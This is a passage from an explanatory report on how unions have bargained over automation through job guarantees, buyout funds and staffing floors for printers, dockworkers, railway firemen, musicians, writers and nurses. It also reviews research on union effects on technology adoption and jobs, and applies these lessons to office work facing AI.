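| New York printers | Jobs for life | No trade left to enter | Shrank as members left |
| West Coast dockworkers | Pay guarantee and retirement money, if fully registered | No share of the 1960 fund | Shrank until the 1970s; grew later in Los Angeles and Long Beach |
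| Coal miners | Higher pay for those who kept their jobs | Far fewer openings | Shrank, with heavy job losses |
| GM car workers | Nearly full pay until 2009 | Fewer openings where machines replaced people | 1,600 in the jobs bank at its end |

The printers fit it best. The miners don't fit it, because hundreds of thousands of existing workers lost their jobs, and their children lost any chance of being hired.

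The dockworkers' union, the ILWU, shrank at first after selling its work rules. But between 2002 and about 2018, ILWU jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach increased by more than 60 percent, according to the Pacific Maritime Association. The association represents employers, who had an interest in showing that automation was harmless, and most of the growth came before any terminal was automated. Still, the increase shows that a union can sell its work rules and grow again if demand for its members' work rises enough.

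Those who get in are also well paid. Full-time registered dockworkers on the West Coast earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*, and they still have a pay guarantee.

It is also unclear how much the deals harmed newcomers. Young people would not have had long careers as Linotype operators even if the union had refused to sign. The *Post* turned down a computer, but newspapers elsewhere could still buy one and produce a cheaper paper. Newcomers did lose a share of the money. A deal could have put some of it into training or starter jobs in growing departments, but newcomers had no vote on it.

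### Could office workers get similar deals?

In the deals that protected workers best, the workforce was fairly small or near retirement, it controlled something the employer badly needed, the savings were easy to see, and the technology took years to spread. Office workers facing AI have these advantages less often.

#### The cost of a guarantee

Suppose the insurer with 400 claims handlers pays each of them $60,000 a year and could manage with 250 by using AI. Cutting the other 150 jobs would save it $9 million a year, before the cost of the AI system.

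A fund like the dockworkers', at 5 percent of payroll, would cost the insurer $1.2 million a year. The insurer could easily afford that, but divided among 150 people it comes to only $8,000 each.

A guarantee like the printers' would cost more. If a tenth of the handlers left each year and the insurer replaced none of them, it would take between four and five years to get down to 250. Paying the handlers it didn't need until then would cost about $23 million in total, which less than three years of its eventual savings would cover.

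High turnover can therefore make a guarantee affordable even when few people are close to retirement. But fewer handlers may leave once they have a job for life, just as older longshoremen stayed on for a better payment.

The insurer also has to guess what AI will be able to do next. If the system could soon replace all 400 handlers, the same guarantee might cost as much as $240 million over the decades until the last of them left. The newspapers knew more clearly what they were promising because they knew which jobs the new typesetting machines would replace. An insurer might accept a guarantee that lasted five years or covered only the first 150 jobs, but it seems much less likely to accept one for life.

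#### Leverage and timing

A shipping company that can't unload in Los Angeles has few good alternatives, but an employer whose claims handlers go on strike may be able to send the work to another office, a contractor or the AI system itself. The claims handlers' position is closer to that of the *Daily News* printers in May 1974 than to that of the dockworkers in 1960.

Claims handlers would have more leverage if they bargained before the system works well, while a strike would still delay thousands of claims. The ILWU started planning its buyout deal in 1957, years before containers halved its members' hours. The printers waited until a newspaper had shown it could publish without them. They still got an excellent deal, but other unions that wait may not be as lucky.

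Office workers in government are better placed to bargain, because many already have a union and a city can't move its licensing office to another state. City managers also have to answer to voters if services fail. But some public employees can't legally strike, and a city may have little money for a buyout if AI mainly improves the service without cutting its costs.

#### Measuring the savings

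Dock employers could count tons per hour, so both sides could see that ending the old rules was worth a lot of money. The gains from an AI assistant are often harder to find. If it saves each of an insurer's 400 claims handlers half an hour a day, that equals 25 full-time jobs, assuming an eight-hour day. But the insurer saves no wages unless it cuts staff or takes on more work.

A union that asks for a share of savings in these conditions could spend years arguing about how to calculate them. A fixed payment, like the dockworkers' $5 million a year, is simpler because nobody has to measure the savings, but the union might accept too little. A short agreement, or a payment that rises with the number of claims the AI decides, would reduce that risk.

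#### The speed of change

The *Times* took four years to phase out its Linotypes, and the first robots arrived in Los Angeles six years after the ILWU agreed to them. Delays like these let many workers retire or find other work. An insurer could give 400 claims handlers access to an AI agent in an afternoon, though it would probably take much longer to trust the agent with difficult claims and reorganise the office around it.

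A contract can spread job cuts over time. If the insurer agreed to cut no more than 40 handlers' jobs a year, ordinary departures would cover nearly all of the reduction in the early years. The insurer would also have more time to train people for particular vacancies.

None of this would help much if the insurer went bankrupt in the third year, because guarantees at a single company depend on its survival, as the car workers discovered. The dockworkers' fund was safer because many employers paid into it and the union shared control of the money. An insurance workers' union could ask for the same arrangement, but it would first need several insurers to bargain together.

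## Do rules fixing the number of workers hold?

A staffing floor is a rule that sets the minimum number of workers on a task, machine, shift or production. Unions have won floors for trains, theatre orchestras, cranes and hospital wards, sometimes long before the technology that later threatened those jobs existed. Some floors have lasted for decades, but employers have bought out or reduced many others. In 1963 Congress set up a board that removed one of the best known.

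### How a floor changes the savings

In an invented example, a port terminal has 20 yard cranes with one operator each, and each operator costs $200,000 a year. A remote-control system that costs $2 million a year would let five operators run all 20 cranes. The terminal would save $3 million a year in wages, or $1 million after paying for the system. A clause requiring 60 days' notice would delay that gain by two months, costing the terminal about $160,000. A minimum of one operator per crane would eliminate the wage saving.

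The terminal's operator might still want the system if it also let cranes stack containers more tightly, so the same yard could handle more traffic.

| What the system would bring in each year | With 60 days' notice | With one operator per crane |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million in saved wages | Terminal gains $1 million a year, after a delay | Terminal would lose $2 million a year, so it doesn't buy |
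| $4 million from extra traffic | Terminal gains $2 million a year, after a delay | Terminal gains $2 million a year |
| Both | Terminal gains $5 million a year, after a delay | Terminal gains $2 million a year |

A floor on the number of workers discourages the employer from buying systems whose only benefit is a smaller payroll, but leaves it free to buy systems that raise output or quality. A floor is also easier to enforce than a ban on AI layoffs, because the union only has to count the people at work rather than prove why a job disappeared.

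How well the rule protects jobs depends heavily on what it counts. A floor of one operator per crane doesn't protect jobs if the terminal replaces 20 cranes with ten faster ones. And if 15 of the operators have nothing to do, the floor wastes $3 million a year, some of which customers will probably pay.

### Railway firemen

Firemen fed the fire on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives didn't need this work, but from 1933 the firemen's union persuaded individual railways to keep a fireman on them. In 1937 nearly all American railways signed an agreement to put a fireman on practically every diesel, according to the history in the D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co* (1967).

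The railways switched almost completely to diesels despite the rule requiring a fireman. Diesels were cheaper to fuel and maintain than steam engines, so they were worth buying even with one aboard.

By the 1950s the railways were losing business to other kinds of transport. In 1959 they proposed to remove firemen from freight and yard trains and abolish the rules on crew size. The unions answered by demanding at least one conductor and two brakemen on every crew. A presidential commission reported in 1962 that freight and yard trains rarely needed a fireman for safety (*Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.*, D.C. Circuit, 1969). The railways broadly accepted the report, but the unions didn't.

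In March 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the two sides had exhausted the legal procedures for settling the dispute, so the railways could impose the new rules and the unions could strike. The firemen's union represented only about 27,800 of the 670,000 employees at the largest railways, or 4.1 percent, according to the National Mediation Board's *PEB 164 Report*. A dispute over the firemen's jobs still threatened to stop trains across the country. Congress responded by imposing arbitration, which it had never done before in peacetime, according to Time.

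Arbitration Board 282 ruled in November 1963 that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary". The Harvard Crimson (1963), which put the number of firemen at 40,000, reported that the railways could eliminate 90 percent of the jobs but would dismiss only 3,500 people. Most of the others would stay until they died, retired, quit or received an offer of a comparable job. The board's one safety condition was that no yard engine could run without a fireman until it had a working dead-man control, which stops the engine if the driver lets go.

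The award expired in 1966 after two years. The D.C. Circuit held that the new staffing levels would stay in force, instead of reverting to the old floor, until they were changed through the normal bargaining procedures. The court also found that the railways had broken their duty to bargain with the firemen over future rules, so the dispute continued until 1972. By then the firemen's union had become part of the United Transportation Union, which agreed that the railways could phase out the remaining freight firemen by attrition. The fireman's post became mainly a training position for future drivers.

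The minimum staffing rule in the railways' 1937 agreement eventually failed, but it lasted long enough for many of the workers it originally protected to finish their careers. A fireman who was 30 when the railways signed the agreement would have turned 65 in 1972.

### Reset type and theatre orchestras

Newspaper advertisements often arrived as ready-made moulds, so the paper did not need to set the type. A printers' union rule still required the paper's own printers to set the same advertisement, correct it and throw it away. They called this work "bogus". Like the minimum crew size for cranes, the rule removed the wage saving from a new method, but it did so by making the newspaper pay for typesetting it never used.

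In 1947 Congress tried to stop such practices by forbidding unions to make an employer pay for work that nobody does, but the Supreme Court read the ban very narrowly. In *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. NLRB* (1953), it held that bogus was lawful because the printers did set the type, even though the work was pointless. On the same day, in *NLRB v. Gamble Enterprises*, it allowed the musicians' union to insist that a theatre hire a local orchestra when a travelling band performed there, because the local musicians were willing to play. A union in the United States can therefore demand that an employer hire more workers than it needs, as long as its members turn up and work. In New York, bogus could not last after the printers traded control over typesetting for guaranteed jobs in 1974.

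Broadway's orchestra minimums have lasted longer. The musicians' contract sets a minimum number of players for each theatre, with higher minimums for larger theatres. In 2003 the producers proposed abolishing the minimums, and some had prepared to replace striking musicians with computer-generated music. The musicians struck in March, and actors and stagehands refused to cross their picket lines. Almost every Broadway musical closed for four days. The settlement kept the minimums but cut them at the largest theatres from about 25 players to 18 or 19.

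The musicians had a better argument than the printers, because an audience can hear the difference between a live orchestra and a recording. They also had the support of people the producers couldn't replace. Even so, they accepted a cut of about a quarter in the minimum orchestra size. The contract also lets a producer ask for an orchestra below the minimum on artistic grounds, which is reasonable for a rock musical that needs only five players.

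### Cranes on the East Coast

The most important recent floor on staffing is in the contract between the East Coast dockworkers' union, the ILA, and the employers at ports from Maine to Texas. They signed it in March 2025, after a three-day strike the previous October, and it runs until September 2030. Top pay rises from $39 to $63 an hour over its term. Higher pay gives employers more reason to automate, so the rules on automation matter more than they did under the old contract.

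The *Master Contract* of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' group, bars employers from using fully automated terminals or container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". The ban therefore wouldn't cover a great deal of partly automated equipment, such as a crane that works alone until a person guides the container down the last few feet.

The rules on semi-automated equipment matter more in practice:

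- An employer must notify the union before it buys new technology, and can't introduce it until the two sides have agreed on staffing or an arbitrator has decided.
- Nobody may operate the cranes that load and unload ships by remote control.
- Employers may run new yard cranes remotely, but the operator must control the container's vertical and horizontal movement.
- Each new yard crane must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

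The union has no veto apart from the outright bans. Local talks can last 120 days, and a joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining issues. If it can't, an arbitrator makes a final ruling. An employer willing to keep an operator on each crane can therefore expect to get new cranes, though it may wait seven months or more.

Staffing is negotiated locally when only ships are being served. In *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written before the full text was public, Labor Notes expected the promised job per crane to cover semi-automated cranes already in use. But the signed contract leaves those cranes with their existing staffing. Labor Notes also pointed out that one job per crane is still less labour than a traditional yard needs.

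The same contract preserves earlier cuts to the minimum size of each longshore gang, by two people in 1996 and one more in 1998, though employers couldn't make those cuts among drivers or crane operators.

#### The penalty for ignoring the floor

If an audit finds that a terminal has broken the technology rules, the terminal must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a full year. This may be too little to deter a big terminal. From October 2026 an experienced operator earns $54 an hour, and the employer pays another $19 an hour towards local benefits. Keeping an operator on one crane for 4,000 hours a year would cost about $292,000. If one person could run four cranes, a terminal with 36 cranes could save about $7.9 million a year in wages and benefits by ignoring the minimum staffing rule.

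But the union may also withhold labour from a terminal that is in violation and won't admit it. A terminal that can't unload ships would lose far more than it could save on crane operators.

#### Are the cranes more productive?

The employers' main argument, in USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024), is that most ports have no room to expand and can grow only by stacking containers more tightly, as rail-mounted cranes do. They cite a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment. It nearly doubled its volume with the new cranes, and its daily workforce grew from about 600 to nearly 1,200.

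These figures support the employers' case less than they might seem to. If volume and staff both doubled, each worker was handling about as many containers as before. The gain came from using the land better, which a minimum staffing rule doesn't prevent. The cranes would probably have been worthwhile even with an operator on each one.

SupplyChainBrain's *ILA EVP Says Port Automation is ‘Everyone’s Fight’* (2024) reports that Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, argued that 95 percent of the cranes' work is fully automated and that an operator steps in only for the last six feet above a truck. He said the cranes were no more productive than equipment that people drive, and asked why manufacturers couldn't build such equipment to stack just as tightly. He said the union's workforce in New York and New Jersey fell from 50,000 to 4,500 after containers arrived.

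Neither side is a neutral judge of productivity. *A Message from ILA International Executive Vice President Dennis A. Daggett* cites studies showing that a well-equipped worker is more productive than a robot, but the union commissioned some of them. The New York Sun's *Longshoremen Union Sues To Block Efforts To Improve Automation* reports that ports in New York and New Jersey move about 58 containers an hour, against 79 to 113 at some Asian ports, and blames the union's staffing rules. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staffing. For instance, some foreign ports mainly transfer containers between ships, which is a different job from loading them onto trucks.

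#### What has happened in Virginia

Virginia's port authority ordered 36 rail-mounted cranes for a terminal in Norfolk in 2023, before the current contract. The union sued the authority in August 2025, alleging that it had interfered with the contract by having the cranes installed without the required consultation. The authority replied that it wasn't the employer. Virginia law bars state agencies from bargaining with unions, so a separate operating company employs the dockworkers and belongs to the employers' group.

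Chirls reports in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026, mainly on technical grounds, and that the union may file it again. If the authority's argument succeeded, it would expose a gap in the contract, because the body that buys the equipment could say it never signed the rules on buying it.

The union may have made more progress through the contract's procedures. In December 2025 a joint union-employer committee met for two days to discuss Virginia, and the ILA said the committee had treated both sides fairly. Six more cranes arrived on November 9, 2026, and the port expects to finish the project in spring 2027, according to The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026).

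So the contract has not kept semi-automated cranes out of Norfolk, and they may not eliminate many jobs there. The Port of Virginia's *Creating Opportunities* reports that local union membership has grown by 17 percent since 2017 and that hours have kept pace with cargo. But that growth depends on trade, and the floor on the number of workers will matter most if trade falls.

The ILA seems to know it will have to defend the floor again in 2030. In August 2026 its president, Harold Daggett, urged members to keep moving many containers per hour to counter the threat of automation, according to the ILA's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026).

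### Writers' rooms

In 2023, television writers won a minimum staffing rule that does not mention AI. Once a studio has ordered a series, it must generally hire at least three writers for a season of up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for a longer one. The writers were responding to "mini-rooms", in which a few people planned a season quickly and cheaply. But the rule would also apply if an AI system drafted the scripts, so a studio making a ten-episode drama would still have to hire at least five writers. The guild's separate AI terms protect the fee for a script but not the number of people who work on the series.

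The 2023 agreement also required many series to employ two writers during production, in addition to the showrunner. According to the WGA, the 2026 agreement extends this rule to pay-television and high-budget streaming series whose writers' room overlaps with production by up to three weeks. The extension applies to new seasons whose rooms open from January 2027. Without it, a small schedule change could have affected whether a series had to employ the two writers.

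AI could weaken the staffing minimum in ways the two sides may not have expected in 2023. The minimum doesn't apply if one person writes the whole season. Few writers can do that on a normal schedule, but more might with a good drafting tool, and studios would then have a reason to prefer them. A tool that sped up the work could also shorten the time writers spend in the room. Five writers employed for 20 weeks get 100 weeks of work between them, but only 40 if the room closes after eight.

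The staffing minimum also cannot make studios order more television. The WGA itself says that a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of jobs.

### Nurses

Nurse-to-patient ratios have the strongest safety argument of any staffing minimum discussed here. California has enforced them in hospitals since 2004. A nurse in intensive care may have no more than two patients, and since 2005 a nurse on a general medical or surgical ward may have no more than five.

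Aiken and colleagues (2010), in *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States*, surveyed more than 22,000 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They estimated that matching California's nurse-to-patient ratios on surgical wards would have meant 13.9 percent fewer surgical deaths in New Jersey and 10.6 percent fewer in Pennsylvania. These estimates come from comparing different hospitals, and well-staffed hospitals may also be better in other ways. Cook and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes*, compared California's hospitals before and after the law. They found more nurses per patient but no convincing improvement in the two patient safety measures they studied.

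The Australian state of Queensland offers a better test because it introduced ratios in 2016 at some public hospitals but not others. *Effects of Nurse-to-Patient Ratio Legislation on Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Readmissions, and Length of Stay* (McHugh and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals that had to meet the ratios with 28 that did not. The odds that a patient died within 30 days fell by about 11 percent in the first group and did not fall in the second. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved roughly twice what the extra nurses cost. The government had not chosen the hospitals at random, but on balance the evidence suggests that extra nurses save lives. It is much less clear that five patients per nurse is a better limit than four or six.

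If an AI system saved each nurse an hour of paperwork per shift, a California hospital couldn't use that time to give each nurse a sixth patient. It would have to benefit in other ways, such as less overtime or better care. It might also cut clerks or nursing assistants, whom the ratios don't protect.

### When floors last

A safety argument helps a minimum staffing rule survive only while people believe it. The railway firemen lost much of their case once the commission found that trains rarely needed them, and a dead-man control could meet the remaining concern in the yards. Hospitals may one day argue that software that watches patients for signs of trouble can meet the safety concern behind nurse staffing minimums. Nurses would then need evidence that patients on wards with the software still do better when there are more nurses.

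A minimum number of workers can last longer if it is set by law rather than by contract. Arkansas had required minimum train crews since the early 1900s, and the Supreme Court upheld its laws in 1968, years after Board 282 had allowed railways to remove most firemen. An employer can't get rid of a law by offering the union more money. But a government can suspend it, as California did when it let hospitals exceed its limits on patients per nurse during the pandemic.

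Controlling a bottleneck gives a small group of workers the power to win a staffing floor, but it also gives the government a reason to intervene, as Congress did in 1963 to prevent a national rail strike. In October 2024, President Biden declined to use his legal power to interrupt the ILA dockworkers' strike, and that December President-elect Trump publicly backed the union's position on automation. The union's staffing floor might look quite different if either had sided with the employers.

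The dockworkers also benefit from one contract for the whole East Coast, since no port there can undercut another by running new cranes with fewer people. Ships can still go elsewhere, including to West Coast ports that are free to automate, and the Pacific Maritime Association says competition among North American ports is intensifying. The detour may be affordable for cargo bound for Chicago, even if it costs too much for cargo bound for Boston.

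The insurer with 400 claims handlers has no such protection from competition. If its union won a minimum of 400 handlers, rivals could do the same work with 250, and nearly all of them would be free to do so because so few finance workers have a union. A limit on how many claims each handler may decide in a day would be easier to defend, because the union could argue that it gives customers fairer decisions. But the insurer could avoid the limit by giving most claims to the AI system, unless the contract also required a person to decide each one.

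## Do unionised workplaces adopt less technology, or adopt it differently?

In Europe, workplaces where a union or works council represents employees seem to adopt new technology about as readily as others. Older American research found that unions reduced some kinds of investment. The larger differences appear after adoption, when existing workers are more likely to keep their jobs where employees are represented, while employers there often hire fewer new people. Most of this evidence concerns robots and other technology older than generative AI. Nobody appears to have measured the causal effect of an AI clause in a collective agreement.

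Simply comparing unionised workplaces with others would be misleading. In 2015, 89 percent of German workers in plants with more than 500 employees had a works council, against 9 percent in plants with 5 to 50 (figures cited in Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025, *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*). Large establishments are also among the most likely to use generative AI (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*). Works councils would therefore appear to encourage AI use even if they had no effect on it.

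Causation can also run the other way. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018 and suggests that robots helped to weaken unions. A region with many robots and few union members might then look like proof that unions keep robots out. The most convincing studies avoid these problems by using a rule that gave workers representation in some firms but not in similar ones.

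### Speed of adoption

Economists first looked for signs that the risk of hold-up makes unionised firms invest less. *Unions and Innovation*, by van Reenen and Menezes-Filho, reviewed 31 studies, 14 of which measured spending on research and development (R&D). IZA World of Labor's *Unions and investment in intangible capital* reports that unions reduced R&D in the United States but that researchers did not find the same effect elsewhere.

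A later statistical summary of many studies, *Unions and Innovation: New Insights From the Cross-Country Evidence*, is less favourable to unions, finding that they depressed investment in innovation in every country it covers. The effect has shrunk over time and seems larger where labour markets are more flexible, so Europe and America may differ only in degree. One possible reason for the difference is that a union bargaining with a single firm, as is usual in America, can claim a share of that firm's returns.

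R&D is also a poor measure of adoption, because an insurer can rent an AI agent without doing any research. Productivity might be a better measure. Hirsch (2003), in *What Do Unions Do for Economic Performance?*, concluded that the average effect of American unions on productivity was close to zero, with wide variation between workplaces. That would be surprising if unions had left most firms with badly outdated equipment, but experienced staff could also make up for old machines.

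A German reform allows a cleaner test of hold-up. Some German companies had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory board. This board appoints the executives, can dismiss them and makes major decisions (NBER, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*). In August 1994 the government dropped the requirement for certain newly founded companies but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared companies founded shortly before and after that date.

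The companies with worker directors had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital than those without, paid no higher wages and outsourced less. If hold-up were a serious problem, they should have invested less. But workers with a third of the seats can be outvoted, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a union could veto an investment or claim a share of the profits.

Evidence on representation inside the workplace is consistent with this. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, found in a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European establishments that those with a union or works council were more likely to use robots and advanced digital tools, such as software that analyses production data. The link was stronger in countries with highly centralised wage-setting, where workplace representatives have less influence over pay. The link faded once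 the researchers controlled for how much say representatives had over training, working time and work organisation.

The researchers tested whether representation caused the difference by studying Italy, where workers can set up a representative body if their firm has more than 15 employees. Firms just above and just below that size should otherwise be similar. Representation raised the share of firms acquiring advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no clear effect on robots. The results vary with the statistical method, and other Italian regulations also change near the same size, although the researchers tried to account for them. A result for firms with about 15 employees may not hold for a hospital chain or a film studio.

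However, Belloc and colleagues cite 2019 German research by Genz and others, which found that works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in workplaces with many physically demanding jobs, where they increased it. Employees may be more willing to accept machines that take over physically hard work than software that takes over the interesting parts of their jobs.

Findeisen and colleagues found no systematic difference in robot adoption between German plants with and without works councils. Among first-time adopters, plants with works councils had about as many robots per worker as the others, but the share of their robots behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher. Fenced robots are generally large and highly productive, whereas cheaper robots often work alongside people. This comparison covers only 187 plants, and the researchers treat it as descriptive.

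### Robots as a way to avoid bargaining

A firm might also adopt robots because it has a strong union. *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) models firms that buy their equipment before they negotiate wages, so workers can claim higher wages if the equipment is hard to resell, as in Grout's analysis. Firms can respond by investing less or by buying robots, which can't strike. The model predicts that strong unions reduce investment in equipment that needs workers but increase investment in machines that replace them. This could help reconcile the older findings on hold-up with the newer ones on robots.

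Presidente tested the idea with data on 53 countries from 1993 to 2013. Robots spread faster where institutions favoured labour, for instance where more workers belonged to unions. The link was stronger in industries whose equipment is hard to resell, such as carmaking. Japan is one exception. Its carmakers had roughly 100 robots per 1,000 employees, as many as carmakers in Belgium and France, although union agreements covered less than 20 percent of Japanese workers.

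The data describe whole industries, so they can't show whether unionised firms or their non-union competitors bought the robots. Presidente accepts that the relationship may not be causal. The European survey also fits the theory poorly, since Belloc and colleagues found no sign that a history of strikes explained why workplaces with representation used more technology.

Unions may affect innovation in products as well as in production methods. *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation*, which uses workplace data from Britain and Norway, finds that local bargaining leads to more new products, sometimes along with new technology. An insurer with local bargaining might, for example, use AI to offer a new kind of cover instead of using it to decide existing claims with fewer people.

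### Number of jobs

The best evidence on jobs comes from Findeisen and colleagues, who followed 17,721 production workers in 718 German plants. They matched each worker in a plant that adopted its first robots between 2015 and 2018 with a worker in a plant without robots. Matched workers had comparable pay and experience, were in the same industry and type of occupation, and were either both in plants with a works council or both in plants without one. Findeisen and colleagues then compared the effect of robots in plants with and without councils.

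In plants with a works council, robots made existing workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer. This effect is large, because only about 12 percent of all the workers had left their original plant after three years. In plants without a council, robots did not raise retention, and workers became about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job anywhere.

Works councils protected workers mainly where employers could easily find replacements. Where labour was scarce, plants without a council kept their workers at similar rates to plants with one. Workers aged 55 and over gained most, because younger workers who lost their jobs usually found new ones. Among older workers affected by robots, having a council raised the likelihood of being employed by 2 percentage points.

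Total employment grew by similar amounts in plants with and without works councils, but those with councils hired fewer new people. The councils therefore affected who held the jobs more than the number of jobs.

Because works councils were not assigned at random, plants that have one may also have more patient owners or better managers, who could also protect jobs during automation. The researchers got similar results after allowing for plant size and for other investments made at the same time, but they couldn't rule out every such difference.

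An earlier study, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), looked at whole regions of Germany. It estimated that each new robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014, while services gained roughly as many. It then divided the regions by the share of workers who belonged to a union in 1993. The table shows the effect of one extra robot per 1,000 workers on the growth of manufacturing employment.

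| Contribution to manufacturing employment growth, 1994–2014 | Regions with more union members | Regions with fewer union members |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who stayed at their original plant | +0.26 percentage points | +0.13 percentage points |
| People who entered the labour market after 1994 | −0.13 percentage points | −0.42 percentage points |
| Total, including other groups | −0.26 percentage points | −0.75 percentage points |

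The total loss was about three times as large where unions were weaker. But the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the gap, and Dauth and colleagues don't claim that unions caused it.

#### Who misses out

The German regional figures suggest that newcomers lost less where unions were stronger, but several other studies find the opposite. *Robots and unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin) examines 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. As robots spread, industrial employment among young and less-educated workers fell more in countries with higher union membership. Countries differ in many ways besides their unions, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar plants.

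Using data on individual establishments, *Unions and Automation Risk* finds that automation can lead employers to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, and that a union cancels out this increase. This fits the lower hiring in German plants with works councils.

One explanation, from the economist Huetsch, is that a firm that expects to automate has good reason to stop hiring years in advance if layoffs are expensive. In American local labour markets since 1980, young workers' pay and employment fell further relative to older workers' where more of the workers exposed to automation belonged to unions. Total employment in the exposed occupations also fell faster in those markets.

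Suppose an insurer with 400 claims handlers expects to need only 250 in four years. If it can lay people off freely, it may keep filling vacancies until the AI system is ready, but if its union contract bans layoffs, it may stop hiring now. The ban would protect the current handlers but make the workforce shrink sooner. In Huetsch's model, unions reduce the cost of automation to older workers by up to 4 percent of their lifetime consumption and raise it for people who enter the occupation during the change.

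Unions can also change which jobs a firm wants to fill. Kostøl and Svarstad (2023), in *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change*, studied all Norwegian workplaces from 2000 to 2014. They separated the effect of unions from other differences between workplaces by using changes in the tax treatment of union members, which made joining more or less attractive for reasons unrelated to technology.

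Research on Norway found that unions raised the pay of workers in routine jobs relative to their colleagues, which made employers want fewer of them. The right-to-manage model predicts this, because employers respond to higher wages by choosing different workers or machines. But unions also seemed to influence how many routine workers a firm employed at a given wage, as they would if they also bargained with employers over jobs. Norwegian unions may therefore have encouraged automation by raising pay while resisting some of its effects on employment.

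### Job quality

When robots arrived, German plants with works councils trained more of their workers than similar plants without councils. The table compares the two groups. Findeisen and colleagues report the productivity gap between them in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.

| How far plants with a works council were ahead | Before robots | Around adoption | After adoption |
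|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers receiving training | 5 percentage points | 15 percentage points | 7 percentage points |
| Value added per worker | 12 percent | 16 percent | 30 percent |

Only the training gap around adoption and the productivity gap afterwards are statistically significant. Training rose about as much for low-skilled workers as for high-skilled ones. Job security may partly explain the rise, since workers who expect to stay have more reason to learn to run a particular employer's robots.

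Works councils also seem to have prevented pay cuts. Workers in routine manual jobs who stayed at their plant earned about 3.5 percent more after robots arrived than they would have without a council. Their pay held roughly steady in plants with councils and fell in the others. Works councils can't normally negotiate wages, but they can resist an employer's attempt to move someone into a lower pay grade. For production workers as a whole, the researchers found no effect on wages.

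Dauth and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the extra employment at workers' original plants was in occupations that were new to them. These jobs tended to be better paid and less routine. The study doesn't compare the quality of the new jobs in regions with strong and weak unions, so it can't show whether unions helped workers get them.

Representation may also affect which tasks employers automate. In the European survey, the link between representation and robot use was concentrated in industries where more people did unpleasant or physically demanding work. Belloc and colleagues also found that Italian firms just above the 15-employee threshold provided more training, with no detectable change in hiring or the mix of workers.

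Unionised workers reported more automated management than non-union workers in Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 survey of Americans. According to Equitable Growth, they were 33 percent more likely to report regular automated monitoring and 82 percent more likely to say that a computer regularly assigned their schedules and tasks.

This doesn't mean that unions cause more monitoring. Unions may be more common in the kinds of workplace that use such systems. Union members may also know more about these systems, especially if their contract requires the employer to tell the union about new tracking tools. Workers without a union might be monitored just as closely without realising it.

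### Generative AI

Research on generative AI can't yet separate the effect of unions from other factors. For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed managers at 440 German companies in 2025 and interviewed works council members at 233 of them. Sixty-two percent of the companies used at least one AI application in regular operations, up from 50 percent in a similar survey a year earlier. Works councils therefore don't keep AI out altogether, but every company in the survey had one, so the figures can't show whether adoption would have been faster without them.

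About a third of managers and works council members reported or expected a slight decrease in jobs because of AI. The survey also asked managers at companies that had become more productive with AI what they had done with the gains, and allowed more than one answer.

| Use of the productivity gains | Share of these companies |
|---|---|
| Improving products and reducing errors | 82% |
| Reducing overtime | 70% |
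| Creating more challenging jobs | 68% |
| Reducing work intensity | 47% |
| Reducing staff | 40% |

Works councils may have encouraged some of these choices, but companies without one might have made them too. Managers may also be more willing to talk about better products than about job cuts. Works council members were somewhat more likely than managers to think that AI would intensify work, make individual performance easier to monitor and give employees less freedom to make decisions.

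About half of the councils also reported no real part in planning, introducing or overseeing the technology, despite their legal rights, and only 35 percent had a say at the planning stage. Twenty-eight percent said they disagreed with management about what counted as AI. A study that only compared workplaces with and without councils would therefore group councils that helped choose a system with councils that heard about it afterwards.

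Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, but that job postings and layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI had not changed by a statistically significant amount. The study compared occupations, not unionised and non-union workplaces. Even with a comparison of workplaces, it would be hard to detect whether unions prevented AI layoffs, because there were too few of these layoffs to show up in the national data.

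AI clauses are even harder to evaluate. The Hollywood agreements cover all the major studios at once, so there is no similar studio without the clauses for comparison. In other industries, the unions that win AI clauses may be the ones most willing to strike, and their willingness to strike could protect jobs whatever the contract says about AI.

German workplace agreements may eventually offer a better test. The number of surveyed companies with a specific agreement on AI rose from four in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Among the 160 companies in both surveys, it rose from two to 12. Twelve companies are too few to study changes in jobs or pay reliably, and they may have signed because they were about to introduce AI on a large scale. Researchers would need to find companies that got an agreement for reasons unrelated to their plans for AI, much as employees of Italian firms gain a right to representation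 when the firm hires its sixteenth employee.

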